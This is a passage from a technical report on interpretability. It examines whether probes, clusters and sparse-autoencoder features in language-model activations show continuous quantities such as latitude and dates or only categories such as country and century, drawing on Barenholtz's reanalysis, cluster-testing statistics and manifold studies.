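When whole countries are left out of the probe's training data, the error on them more than doubles but stays far below 0.5. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions and found that the held-out countries tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. For held-out boroughs of New York, the predictions are barely better than chance. For dates, leaving out a block makes almost no difference.

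These results rule out a flat list of countries at right angles, which would give the probe no information about a held-out country, but as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, they don't rule out a richer set of categories. Suppose the representation of a Norwegian city is u_Norway + v_Scandinavia. With Norway left out, the probe can still learn a latitude for v_Scandinavia from Sweden and Denmark, and it will place Norwegian cities near that latitude. The probe then passes the test even though the representation has only yes-or-no features for country and region, and no continuous latitude. However, it would predict the same latitude for every city in Norway, so the within-group correlation would reveal the problem.

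### Barenholtz's reanalysis

Barenholtz reported that correlation for the world places and for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures, in the language models Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Gurnee and Tegmark did not report it.

He also ran the same probes on static word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. No network processes the name, so a probe's success shows how well it can predict from fixed associations between words. For example, the name vectors of places further east are closer to the vectors of British spellings such as "organising", and those of places further west are closer to the vectors of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities.

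The table gives his main results, with latitude before the slash and longitude after it. The "expected" columns are a benchmark, explained below, that is not in his paper.

| Representation | R², places | Within-country r | Expected r | R², year of death | Within-century r | Expected r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
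| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Group-mean predictor | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 0 | – |

The language models do much better than the word vectors overall, but all four representations order places poorly within countries, and none of them beats the group-mean predictor. Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better mostly because they put places in the right country and people in the right century. He argues that richer word associations would bring the same advantage, since places in a country share a language, a currency and institutions.

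How low is a correlation of 0.35? Even a true map would score below 1 if it were noisy, because an error of several degrees matters little across the globe and a great deal within Belgium. Suppose a representation gave each place's true latitude plus an error that had nothing to do with borders. If the best probe has a given R², the variance of that error must be (1/R² − 1) times the variance of latitude. Latitude's own variance within countries is only (1 − η²) of its total. The expected within-country correlation is therefore

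√[(1 − η²) / (1 − η² + 1/R² − 1)].

For latitude within countries, the overall accuracy of Llama-2-7B would suggest a value of 0.48, but the measured value is 0.35. The shortfall is larger for longitude and for Pythia, and largest for the word vectors. All four representations encode less about positions within countries than their overall accuracy would suggest, which supports Barenholtz's reading for places.

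For dates, the evidence doesn't support the explanation that category membership alone makes the quantity look encoded. The measured within-century correlations match almost exactly what a timeline with uniform noise would produce. Half of Llama-2's predictions miss by more than 95 years, which is too coarse to order people within a century. Centuries are also a poor choice of category here because they are intervals of the quantity itself. Dividing any quantity into enough intervals gives an η² close to 1 (here it is 0.996), whatever the network encodes.

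Noise could also explain another piece of Barenholtz's evidence. Replacing each prediction with the probe's average prediction for that country raises Llama-2's R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, and averaging by century raises its R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. But averaging many noisy readings cancels errors on any scale, so R² would improve with or without a real map.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish one Springfield or one Henry from another, so Barenholtz also tested vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. A simple method learns these from the text around links to each article and from the articles it is linked with. For the places and people that have such a vector, the article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death on the same items. Pythia's R² for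 coordinates was about the same as that of the article vectors, but its median error was half as large (1,192 km against 2,448 km), so the two are less alike than their R² suggests. The comparison also favors the article vectors because each one already corresponds to a specific place.

Word associations can contain a continuous map without any country categories, so getting the same result from word vectors doesn't rule out a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) assumes that how often two places appear together in text depends only on the distance between them, and derives what word vectors must then look like. For evenly spaced points on a line, each main component of the vectors is a wave along the line, and the components range from long waves to short ones. A linear probe can combine these waves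 into a position, with each shorter wave adding finer detail. A probe that could pick up only the long waves would place things roughly and order near neighbours badly, which is also what Barenholtz found. Low within-country correlations alone therefore don't distinguish a list of countries from a blurred map.

### What remains after removing the country

Barenholtz then subtracted from each activation vector the part that a linear map could predict from the country label, which is roughly the country's average activation, and trained new probes on what was left. R² fell to 0.01 or less for both latitude and longitude, but the within-country correlations rose. In Llama-2-7B, they rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. In Pythia, they rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

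These results are consistent because they express the same fact on different scales. After the subtraction, every country has about the same average activation, so any linear readout has about the same average for Norway as for Kenya. The readout therefore can't explain the 96% of latitude's variance that lies between countries, which leaves at most 4% to explain. A readout with a correlation of 0.55 explains 0.55², or about 30%, of that remainder, so its R² is only about 0.012.

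The correlation rose because removing the differences between countries let the new probe's weights be fitted to the order of cities within each country. An ordinary probe is fitted to minimise total error, nearly all of which comes from differences between countries, so its weights sort countries well even if they distinguish poorly between cities in the same country. The information about cities was already in the activations, but the first probe recovered it poorly.

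This result matters more for joint encoding than the original R² of 0.88, because it shows that Llama-2-7B's representation of a place contains information about latitude beyond what the country implies. Joint encoding also requires information about the country beyond what the quantity implies, which these experiments don't measure. That could be measured with latitude alone as the quantity, since Norway and Alaska share latitudes, but not with both coordinates, because a point on the map determines the country, just as t determines c in case C.

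The information within countries could also come from finer categories. About a quarter of the place names in the world dataset include a state or province. A feature for each US state would order American places from south to north without any scale of latitude, so state membership alone could make latitude look encoded within the US. Computing the correlation within states would test this.

Barenholtz tested how much of the remaining order the word vectors share. After he also removed whatever the word vectors could predict beyond the country, Llama-2's correlations fell from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. Removing random directions with the same amount of variance lowered them by only 0.01. So word associations can supply some of the order within countries, but a linear map from these word vectors doesn't capture most of it.

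Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that models use something between a list and a scale. They conjecture that models represent each place as a combination of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail. A finer mesh behaves more like a continuous scale in tests on familiar regions, but the two should give different results on new regions.

### Is an unseen continent a fair test?

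Barenholtz held out whole continents, and every representation failed to predict the coordinates of places there. Llama-2-7B's pooled R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both when he split the same places at random. The article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68, and the other representations scored between −0.31 and −0.94.

A defender of the map can reply that this test is too strict, because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes far to the west of nearly all its training data. A straight scale would pass, as cases A and C do, but a gently curved one might fail even though it is a good map. The waves that Karkada and colleagues derive would be an example, since a combination of waves that approximates a straight line over one range can bend away from it outside that range. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific,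 where nothing would lead a network to represent a break. Finally, an uninformed guess also scores well below zero here, so −0.64 may show only that the probe had no information about where the Americas were.

The reply works well for longitude and much less well for latitude. Canada, the northern United States and Central Asia cover most of Europe's latitudes, so a probe trained without Europe does not have to extrapolate in latitude. Its median error on Llama-2 was still 34 degrees for European latitudes, compared with 3 degrees under a random split. For Oceania the error was 54 degrees, although South America and southern Africa cover most of the same range. Only Asia had a reasonably low error, at 6.5 degrees. The probe may still have had to extrapolate in the activations, because European places produce patterns that it had never seen. That could explain the errors for Europe, but it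 would also mean that the latitude readout depends on the region. It would still leave open whether Europe has no scale of latitude or a scale of its own, as in case D.

Environmental scientists have had a similar argument about maps of forests and soils. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews it. Random splits overestimate a map's accuracy when the training sites are clustered, while holding out whole regions underestimates it unless the map is meant for new regions. In one earlier study of forest biomass in central Africa, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the split. The review recommends choosing splits in which test points are as far from training points as they will be in real use. It focuses on map accuracy and notes that models built for explanation may need other tests. For probes, the right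 split depends on the claim. A random split is enough to test whether a probe can place new cities in familiar countries, but the claim that latitude has one scale everywhere has to be tested on countries left out of training.

Leaving out the middle of a range is a fairer test than leaving out an end, where the probe has to extrapolate. Barenholtz did both with historical figures, dividing them into five periods by year of death and leaving out one period at a time. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, slightly below its median of 101 years for all figures under a random split. Guessing the average year of death in the training data would have missed by more than 200 years. The errors were far larger for the earliest and latest periods (509 and 337 years). Pooled over all five periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for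 every kind of static vector. These results are better evidence for a scale than any of the results for places.

A network can pass a comparable test on places too. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities had random numbers for names, so the network could not use spelling or country to infer location. Park also added 100 invented cities in the mid-Atlantic, called Atlantis, and used them to test a probe trained only on the real cities. When the network had learned about Atlantis from the start, the probe placed its cities as accurately as any others. When the network learned about Atlantis later, partly through questions about distance, the probe's errors were almost ten times as large as for a network that had learned about it through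 other questions. So a probe's failure on a new region can also reflect how the network learned about that region. Atlantis lies between the continents, so this probe was also interpolating between places it had trained on. In addition, the network's training questions practically required coordinates.

Satellite data provide an example outside language. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, a 2026 study of 284 European farms, trained predictors of location on vectors computed from satellite observations, leaving out one country at a time for testing. With the best vectors, called AlphaEarth, the average error was 157 to 189 km for farms in the United Kingdom and 217 to 294 km for farms in Ireland, depending on the predictor. When Spain, which has 231 of the farms, was left out, the errors were 232 to 633 km. Predictors can therefore roughly locate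 farms in a new country, at least when the training data include its neighbours.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

The formulas apply to any model, and the η² values of 0.96 and 0.97 are properties of the dataset, so they will be the same for every model tested on these places. The measured correlations and the failure on unseen continents come from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, two small models from 2023, and Barenholtz warns that larger models may do better. Size made little difference within the Llama-2 family, where the proximity error for held-out countries was 0.170 at 7 billion parameters and 0.164 at 70 billion, but this is weak evidence about models trained since then on far more text.

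A search found no rerun of the within-country and held-out checks on newer language models. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest, but it probes several models for coordinates within Los Angeles, where country membership can't help. Before special training, the models' representations showed little coherent spatial organisation, and training on descriptions paired with locations lowered the probes' errors. The probes could still be relying on neighbourhood membership, just as probes for coordinates on a world map could rely on country membership.

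In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) work with commercial models that output one vector per text. They draw an axis between examples from opposite ends of a scale and rank other texts along it. As a control, they draw axes between random examples. This guards against chance but not against the effect of category membership, since vectors grouped only by country would also line up from south to north. For presidential speeches, they also draw the time axis within a single party, so that party can't stand in for date. An equivalent control for latitude would be an axis drawn within a single country.

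Newer models' behaviour is at least consistent with coarse sorting. In *GPSBench* (2026), which asks models to identify places from coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.8% of the time and the right city 23.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B scored about 59% and 1%. However, naming a city is much harder than naming a country, and a model with an accurate map could still confuse two towns 20 km apart. Anyone with access to a newer model's activations can settle the matter more directly, since Gurnee and Tegmark's places and Barenholtz's code are public.

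## Do clusters or sparse features show that a variable is categorical?

The checks so far all start from labels the researcher already has. Another approach is to cluster the activation vectors without using the labels, then see whether the clusters correspond to anything. Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain any, so getting one cluster of cities per country is not enough to show that the network represents country as a category. Toy case C shows how convincing such clusters can look.

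### Cutting a line in two

In case C, the representation is just t, spread evenly from 0 to 1. K-means, probably the most widely used clustering algorithm, looks for k centres that minimise the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With k = 2, a cut at s leaves an average squared distance of

[s³ + (1 − s)³] / 12,

which is smallest at s = 0.5. The two halves explain 75% of the variance, by the formula 1 − 1/K² for K equal pieces.

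The usual score for the quality of clusters is the silhouette. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a point deep inside a tight, isolated cluster and 0 for a point on a border. For a point at t in the lower half of the line,

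a = t² + (0.5 − t)² and b = 0.75 − t.

With two clusters, the average silhouette over the line is 2 − (5/4) ln 3, or about 0.63. It is 0.59 with three clusters and 0.57 with four, and it stays above 0.5 however many pieces we cut the line into. A common rule of thumb counts anything above 0.5 as reasonable structure. The silhouette is undefined for a single cluster, so a researcher who picks the k with the best score will choose two without ever comparing it with one.

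Clustering scores are barely better when the data contain two real groups. Case A consists of two parallel lines, one for each category. K-means separates the lines correctly, but it also explains 75% of the variance, and the silhouette is 0.69. In both cases the clusters match the category c perfectly.

Another popular method is to look for an "elbow". Tibshirani and Walther (2005) explain that the error within clusters tends to fall as k increases and that, according to statistical folklore, the right number of clusters is where the fall flattens out. In case C, the unexplained share falls from 100% to 25%, 11% and 6%, which gives an elbow at two clusters even though the data lie on a line with no groups.

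### Tests for whether groups exist

Several tests compare the clusters with what we'd expect if there were no groups. The tests use different definitions of "no groups", and the choice of definition causes most of their errors on continuous data.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced, compares the error within clusters, Wₖ, with its value on reference data that have no clusters. The usual reference is a set of points spread evenly through a box around the data:

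Gap(k) = (average of log Wₖ over reference data sets) − log Wₖ.

The procedure picks the smallest k at which adding another cluster doesn't raise the gap by more than sampling error. It gets case C right, because the box around an evenly filled line is the line itself. The gap is about zero for every k, so the procedure picks one cluster.

But the result depends on the line's orientation. If the line runs diagonally across two activations, a reference box drawn along the original axes is a filled square. Going from one cluster to two cuts the error to 25% of its original value on the line but only to 62.5% on the square, so the test reports clusters. R Documentation's *clusGap* describes an option to align the box with the principal components, which fixes the problem for straight lines but not for curves. On a circle, ten clusters leave about 3% of the original error, compared with about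 10% on the surrounding square. With k clusters, the error falls roughly as 1/k² on any smooth curve but as 1/k on a filled square, so the gap keeps growing. With enough points, the test will find several clusters on an unbroken circle. This is a serious weakness when testing language models, where ages, dates and colours tend to lie on curves.

Hartigan's dip test has a looser null hypothesis, that the data come from a single-peaked density. *Significance Mode Analysis*, a 2022 paper on finding groups of stars, notes that such tests commonly start from that assumption. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the data's cumulative distribution and the closest cumulative distribution of any single-peaked density. An even spread counts as single-peaked, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis for case C.

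The dip test can miss a real category. Two equally large Gaussian groups produce a single peak if their means are no more than two standard deviations apart, yet at two standard deviations a classifier can sort 84% of the points correctly. The test also works only in one dimension, so the researcher has to choose a direction or curve to project the data onto, and that choice can create peaks. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, tried a related method that projects the data onto a fitted curve and counts peaks. The method found clusters in 71 of 100 data sets drawn from a single Gaussian.

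SigClust takes "no groups" to mean a single Gaussian. It splits the data in two with k-means and computes the cluster index, the share of variance that remains within the clusters. It then does the same on simulated Gaussian data and checks whether the real index is unusually small. For a Gaussian with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along its principal components, Helgeson and Bair give the expected index as

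1 − (2/π) · λ₁ / Σλⱼ.

In one dimension, the expected index for a single Gaussian is 0.36. The index for case C is 0.25, so with enough points SigClust rejects its null hypothesis. The rejection is correct because an even spread isn't Gaussian, but it doesn't show that the data form two groups.

This happens in simulations too. Helgeson and Bair scattered points over the surface of a sphere in five dimensions. The points had no groups, but SigClust reported clusters in 41 or 83 of 100 runs, depending on how it estimated the covariance. Their own test, which replaces the Gaussian with a smoothed version of the data that has only one peak, reported clusters in 7 of 100. They also tried data closer to case C, with 50 evenly spread features and 25 Gaussian ones, and grouped it with hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step. Their test then reported clusters in 12 of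 50 runs, at a threshold that should have allowed two or three. The other tests wrongly reported clusters in 15 to 50 runs.

SigClust can also miss groups when their sizes are very uneven. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows it failing to confirm a split between a few outliers and the main group of points. Lists of cities have uneven groups, since a few large countries usually supply most of the entries.

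A more direct approach is to fit a mixture of groups and a continuous model to some of the data and see which gives the remaining data a higher probability. Held-out data protect against overfitting but not against a poor choice of continuous model. On case C, an even density has an average log-likelihood of 0 per point, compared with about −0.11 for a mixture of two Gaussians, one on each half of the line, and −0.18 for a single Gaussian. If we compared only the mixture and the single Gaussian, the mixture's total log-likelihood would be roughly 70 higher over 1,000 held-out points, which we could mistake for overwhelming evidence of two groups. The comparison is informative only if the continuous model can match the shape of the data, including curves and uneven density. Even then, a mixture with enough components can closely fit any curve.

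A final test is whether the same clusters reappear in new samples. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this test, which measures instability as the average share of points on which two clusterings disagree after matching their labels. The main result is that, for an idealised k-means that always finds the best solution, stability doesn't show that k is right. Whether or not it is, the clusters become perfectly stable as the sample grows if there is a single best way to place k centres, and stay unstable if several placements tie for best.

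There is only one best way to cut an evenly filled line into a given number of pieces, so two, three or twenty clusters are all stable in the limit of large samples, even though the line contains no groups. A circle has infinitely many equally good cuts, so with two clusters, the clusterings from two samples will differ on a quarter of the points on average. Both codes are continuous, and their stability differs only because the circle is rotationally symmetric.

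Stability works better in practice than this suggests. K-means often gets stuck in suboptimal solutions, and on two well-separated Gaussians with k = 3, it splits one in about half of runs and the other in the rest. That instability correctly indicates that three clusters are too many. But *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with two correlated Gaussians in which every resampling method tested selected four or six clusters.

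The choice of inputs can make all of these tests misleading. If a researcher samples only Norwegian and Kenyan cities, a code for latitude alone will have two peaks with a wide gap between them. A perfect test would correctly report two groups, but those groups come from the choice of cities. A test for clusters therefore needs inputs that cover the quantity's range without gaps.

### Testing a difference between clusters

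Testing whether clusters differ on the same data used to form them is a common shortcut, but it doesn't show that a variable is categorical, because the algorithm chooses the groups to be as far apart as possible. In case C with 100 points, the two halves have means of 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. The difference is about 17 standard errors, which is highly significant in a t-test, but the clustering guaranteed that result. Statisticians call this practice double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) defines as using the same data to choose a question and to answer it.

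Even on pure noise, an ordinary test for a difference between clusters rejected a true null hypothesis in 85 to 100% of the simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026). Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* that splitting the sample doesn't help. They clustered one half of the data, assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested for a difference between clusters in that second half. The false positives remained, because assigning points to clusters by their position again guarantees that the clusters differ.

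Their remedy is to compute how often a difference this large would arise among data sets on which the algorithm returns these same clusters. In one of their examples, the two cluster means were 4 units apart. When Gao and colleagues moved the clusters together and apart along the line between their means, the algorithm kept returning them as long as the distance was at least 2.8. The test therefore computes how surprising a distance of 4 is among distances of at least 2.8, instead of among all distances. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends the method to k-means. Both versions require knowing how the noise varies and covaries across features, but Chen and Gao's test does not.

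Even a valid test of this kind doesn't show whether a variable is categorical. Its null hypothesis is that the two clusters have the same true mean. The test guards against mistaking noise for a difference, but splitting a continuous quantity into two clusters also produces a real difference in means. For example, northern cities have a different mean latitude from southern ones, even though latitude is continuous.

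### Types and dimensions in psychology

Psychologists have the same problem with diagnoses. Depression may vary continuously, or it may be a condition that a person either has or doesn't have, and a questionnaire score could fit either. Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to tell the two apart.

One of these, MAXCOV, uses three indicators of the supposed condition, such as sleep, mood and appetite. The researcher sorts people by the first indicator, cuts them into slices and measures the covariance of the other two within each slice. If there are two types, and the indicators are unrelated within each type, the covariance in a slice where a share p of people belong to one type is

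p(1 − p) · d₂ · d₃,

where d₂ and d₃ are the differences between the types' means on the second and third indicators. This is near zero in slices that contain only one type and largest where the types are equally mixed, so the plot has a peak. If there is only a dimension, people within a slice still vary along it by about the same amount everywhere, and the plot is roughly flat.

Later versions simulate two sets of comparison data, one with types and one with only a dimension, both matched to the distributions and correlations of the real indicators. They then check which set produces a plot more like the one from the real data. Most clustering tests have a single null hypothesis and treat any departure from it as evidence of groups. Comparing two simulations is an improvement because the result can also support a continuous alternative with the right shape.

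The same method could work on a network, with readouts from separate sets of activations as the indicators. But taxometric methods assume that the indicators are nearly unrelated within each category. If a representation encodes both a category and a quantity, the quantity makes the indicators covary within each category, so the method is hardest to interpret in the case this report covers.

### Categories without clusters

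Researchers often compare clusters with known labels, using a score such as the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In case C, the index is 1 between the k-means clusters and the category c, although the representation adds nothing about c beyond what t implies. High agreement shows that the largest differences between activations match the labels. If the categories occupy different ranges of a quantity, the quantity alone can produce that agreement. Comparing only inputs with similar values of the quantity removes this explanation.

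Low agreement is also poor evidence against a category. If we stretch the quantity axis in case A until it is more than twice as long as the gap between the categories, k-means with k = 2 will cut across both lines, and its clusters will be unrelated to c. A linear classifier can still predict c perfectly.

High-dimensional spaces make this worse. In one of Helgeson and Bair's simulations, 30 of 100 points belonged to a group that differed from the rest by two standard deviations in each of 50 features, out of 10,000. Along the best direction, the groups are 14 standard deviations apart, so a classifier with the right weights would almost never be wrong. But the difference adds only 1% to the average squared distance between points in different groups, and the silhouette of the true grouping is about 0.005. SigClust didn't detect the groups in any of ten runs. Language model activations pose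 a similar problem, because most of the variation between them has nothing to do with the category being tested.

Projecting the activations onto the classifier's direction would reveal the two groups if the plot uses points that the classifier wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the separation may only reflect overfitting.

Plots made with t-SNE and UMAP need particular care because they can show clusters in data that have none. Both methods place points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together, but they distort larger distances to do so. t-SNE sets a separate distance scale for every point, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours, and it tends to push moderately distant points far apart. UMAP links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes others away. If a continuous scale has a stretch with fewer sampled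 cities, few links may cross it, and the layout can turn it into a wide gap. With a small neighbourhood setting, even pure noise can form clumps.

A plot of principal components is safer in this respect because it is a linear projection, which can hide a gap but can't create one, apart from sampling noise. For t-SNE and UMAP, a useful control is to run the method with the same settings on simulated continuous data that has the same number of points and a similar density.

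### Sparse features for a continuous variable

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem in a different form. Such a model takes an activation vector x and rewrites it using a large dictionary of directions. The encoder computes a strength for each direction, zⱼ, which is zero for most of them on any given input. The decoder then adds up the directions dⱼ in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … .

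Training a sparse autoencoder minimises the error ‖x − x̂‖² between a representation x and its reconstruction x̂, while penalising or limiting the number of active features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A feature that fires only for Norwegian cities looks like a category, but so does one that fires only for cities between 55° and 65° north, which is a range of a continuous quantity.

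The second kind can appear even if latitude is perfectly continuous. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features available, the autoencoder divided the circle into that many overlapping arcs, each with its own feature. More features gave slightly better solutions, just as more clusters always reduce the error of k-means. The researchers chose the number of features, so it isn't evidence about the structure of the circle.

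In principle, a single common manifold can use up a dictionary. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, such a manifold took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million distinct ones. They leave open whether this happens in real models. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the benefit of extra features levelled off early.

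Bhalla and colleagues describe ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold, and all of them are active along it. A circle needs two features, one for each axis of its plane, and their strengths change smoothly as the point moves around the circle. In tiling, different features cover different stretches of the manifold. The extreme form of tiling is shattering, where the stretches hardly overlap and one feature turns off as the next turns on. Dilution lies between capture and shattering. Many redundant features overlap, and no small group of them is enough to represent the manifold.

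They tested these ideas on synthetic data built from known shapes. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed all 48 in random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained autoencoders with 512 features on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. To measure how well the features captured a shape, they kept only as many features as the number of dimensions the shape spans (two for a circle, three for a helix) and computed how much of the shape's variance those features could reconstruct.

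The autoencoder captured the shapes best when about four features could be active. It shared features among unrelated shapes when fewer could be active, and used redundant features for each shape when many more could. So for the same data, whether a continuous variable appears as a smooth coordinate or as a set of separate detectors can depend on one training setting.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 features. None captured the manifolds compactly. The variance explained kept rising well past the number of features that each manifold's dimensions required, which is the sign of dilution. Most of the autoencoders had some features that fired on calendar years with a particular last digit and others that responded to the decade. Features for days of the week responded to single days, although the underlying activations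 formed a circle.

If those features were the network's own categories, different autoencoders should find the same ones. Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement across autoencoders when they compared the features' directions, but strong agreement when they compared activity along a given manifold. Different autoencoders therefore recovered the same continuous shape with mostly different features.

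### Recovering the curve from the features

Since the features for one manifold are scattered through the dictionary, a researcher first has to find them. Features that cover neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions, so comparing directions is unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of which features fire together. They record each feature as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

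p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether features i and j tend to fire together or separately, after accounting for all the other features. Under capture, the couplings within a group are mostly positive because the features fire together, while under shattering they are mostly negative because only one feature fires at a time. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative couplings. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

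On the synthetic data, this method recovered the shapes even when the autoencoder had not captured them. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features each for colours, days and temperature and compared five measures of similarity. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity of direction did not separate them. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unanticipated one that tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, the comparison of measures used only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because features that respond to several things blur the pattern.

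A negative coupling also can't distinguish a tiled quantity from a real category. Features for Norway and Kenya rarely activate together, but the same is true of features for two distant parts of a latitude scale. The order of the overlaps is more informative. On a tiled scale, each feature overlaps with its neighbours, and some inputs activate two adjacent features at intermediate strength. Features for separate categories should not form a chain of overlaps like this.

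The same study includes an example similar to cities and countries. Its prompts gave a latitude and longitude and ended with "are in the country of". Bhalla and colleagues list the resulting geometry as a hierarchical tree, and the geometries for temperature and age as lines. The tree does not by itself show that location is categorical in this model, because the activations come from the prompt's last token, where the next word should be a country. A prompt that ended just before the distance to the equator might give a different shape.

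### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of discrete features on a continuous scale. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains, although it receives tokens rather than characters. They took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

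A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. A dictionary of ten million features contains ten for the count, each of which fires over a limited range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Someone could conclude from the probe alone that the model has a straight number line, or from the features alone that it sorts lines into ten length classes.

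Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components capture 95% of the variation among these averages, and in these six dimensions the averages form a single twisting curve. Two features are active at most points along it. Adding up only the ten features, each at its measured strength, closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. So the ten features and the curve describe the same representation, and the model's estimate of the count can be read either from which features fire and how strongly or from the position along the curve.

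The probe can succeed even though the counts lie on a curve, because a twisting curve can still advance steadily in one direction. According to Gurnee and colleagues, a straight line would be a poor design, because telling 150 counts apart despite noise would require very long vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while all the vectors stay about the same length.

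Features that reappear in dictionaries of different sizes can still be pieces of a continuous scale, so they don't show that the count has ten real categories. Gurnee and colleagues found such features, with very similar ranges in each dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues did not, but they compared different types of dictionary rather than different sizes of one type. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors the features, since the count can't go below zero. This would fit von Luxburg's k-means result that a line with fixed ends has one best division, while a circle has no single best one.

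The task also requires a true category, because the next word either fits on the line or doesn't. Near the end of the network, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next word. The two sets of averages vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we add one average from each set, a flat boundary separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it is too long. On real text, this boundary predicts line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, and some of its errors arise because the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. The category is linearly readable, and some features fire only when the word is too long. But the pairs form an even grid with no gap at the boundary, so a word that just fits lies next to one that is a single character too long.

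## Can a continuous scale have category boundaries in it?

In the line-break example, words that fit and words that don't formed an even grid with no gap between them. A scale can also be continuous within each category and have extra distance at the boundary. Psychologists call this categorical perception, and the best-known example is speech. The sounds "b" and "p" differ in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting, with a boundary at about 20 milliseconds. As *Moving away from deficiency models* explains, listeners easily tell a delay of 10 ms from one of 30 ms, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary. They are poor at telling 40 ms from 60 ms, which differ by the same amount but lie on the same side.

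The effect depends on how researchers measure it. In the usual task, listeners have to remember three sounds. *Grouping in object recognition* describes an easier task, in which they hear one sound and say which of two it was. There they detect much smaller differences, and their accuracy doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. So people can hear detail within a category even when one experiment suggests that they can't.

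Researchers can directly measure distances between a network's activation vectors. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) defines categorical perception as larger distances between categories and smaller ones within them.

### A line with a step in it

A fifth toy representation, case E, shows what this adds to the earlier four. Let c be 1 when t exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, as in case C, and let

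x = (t, hc, 0),

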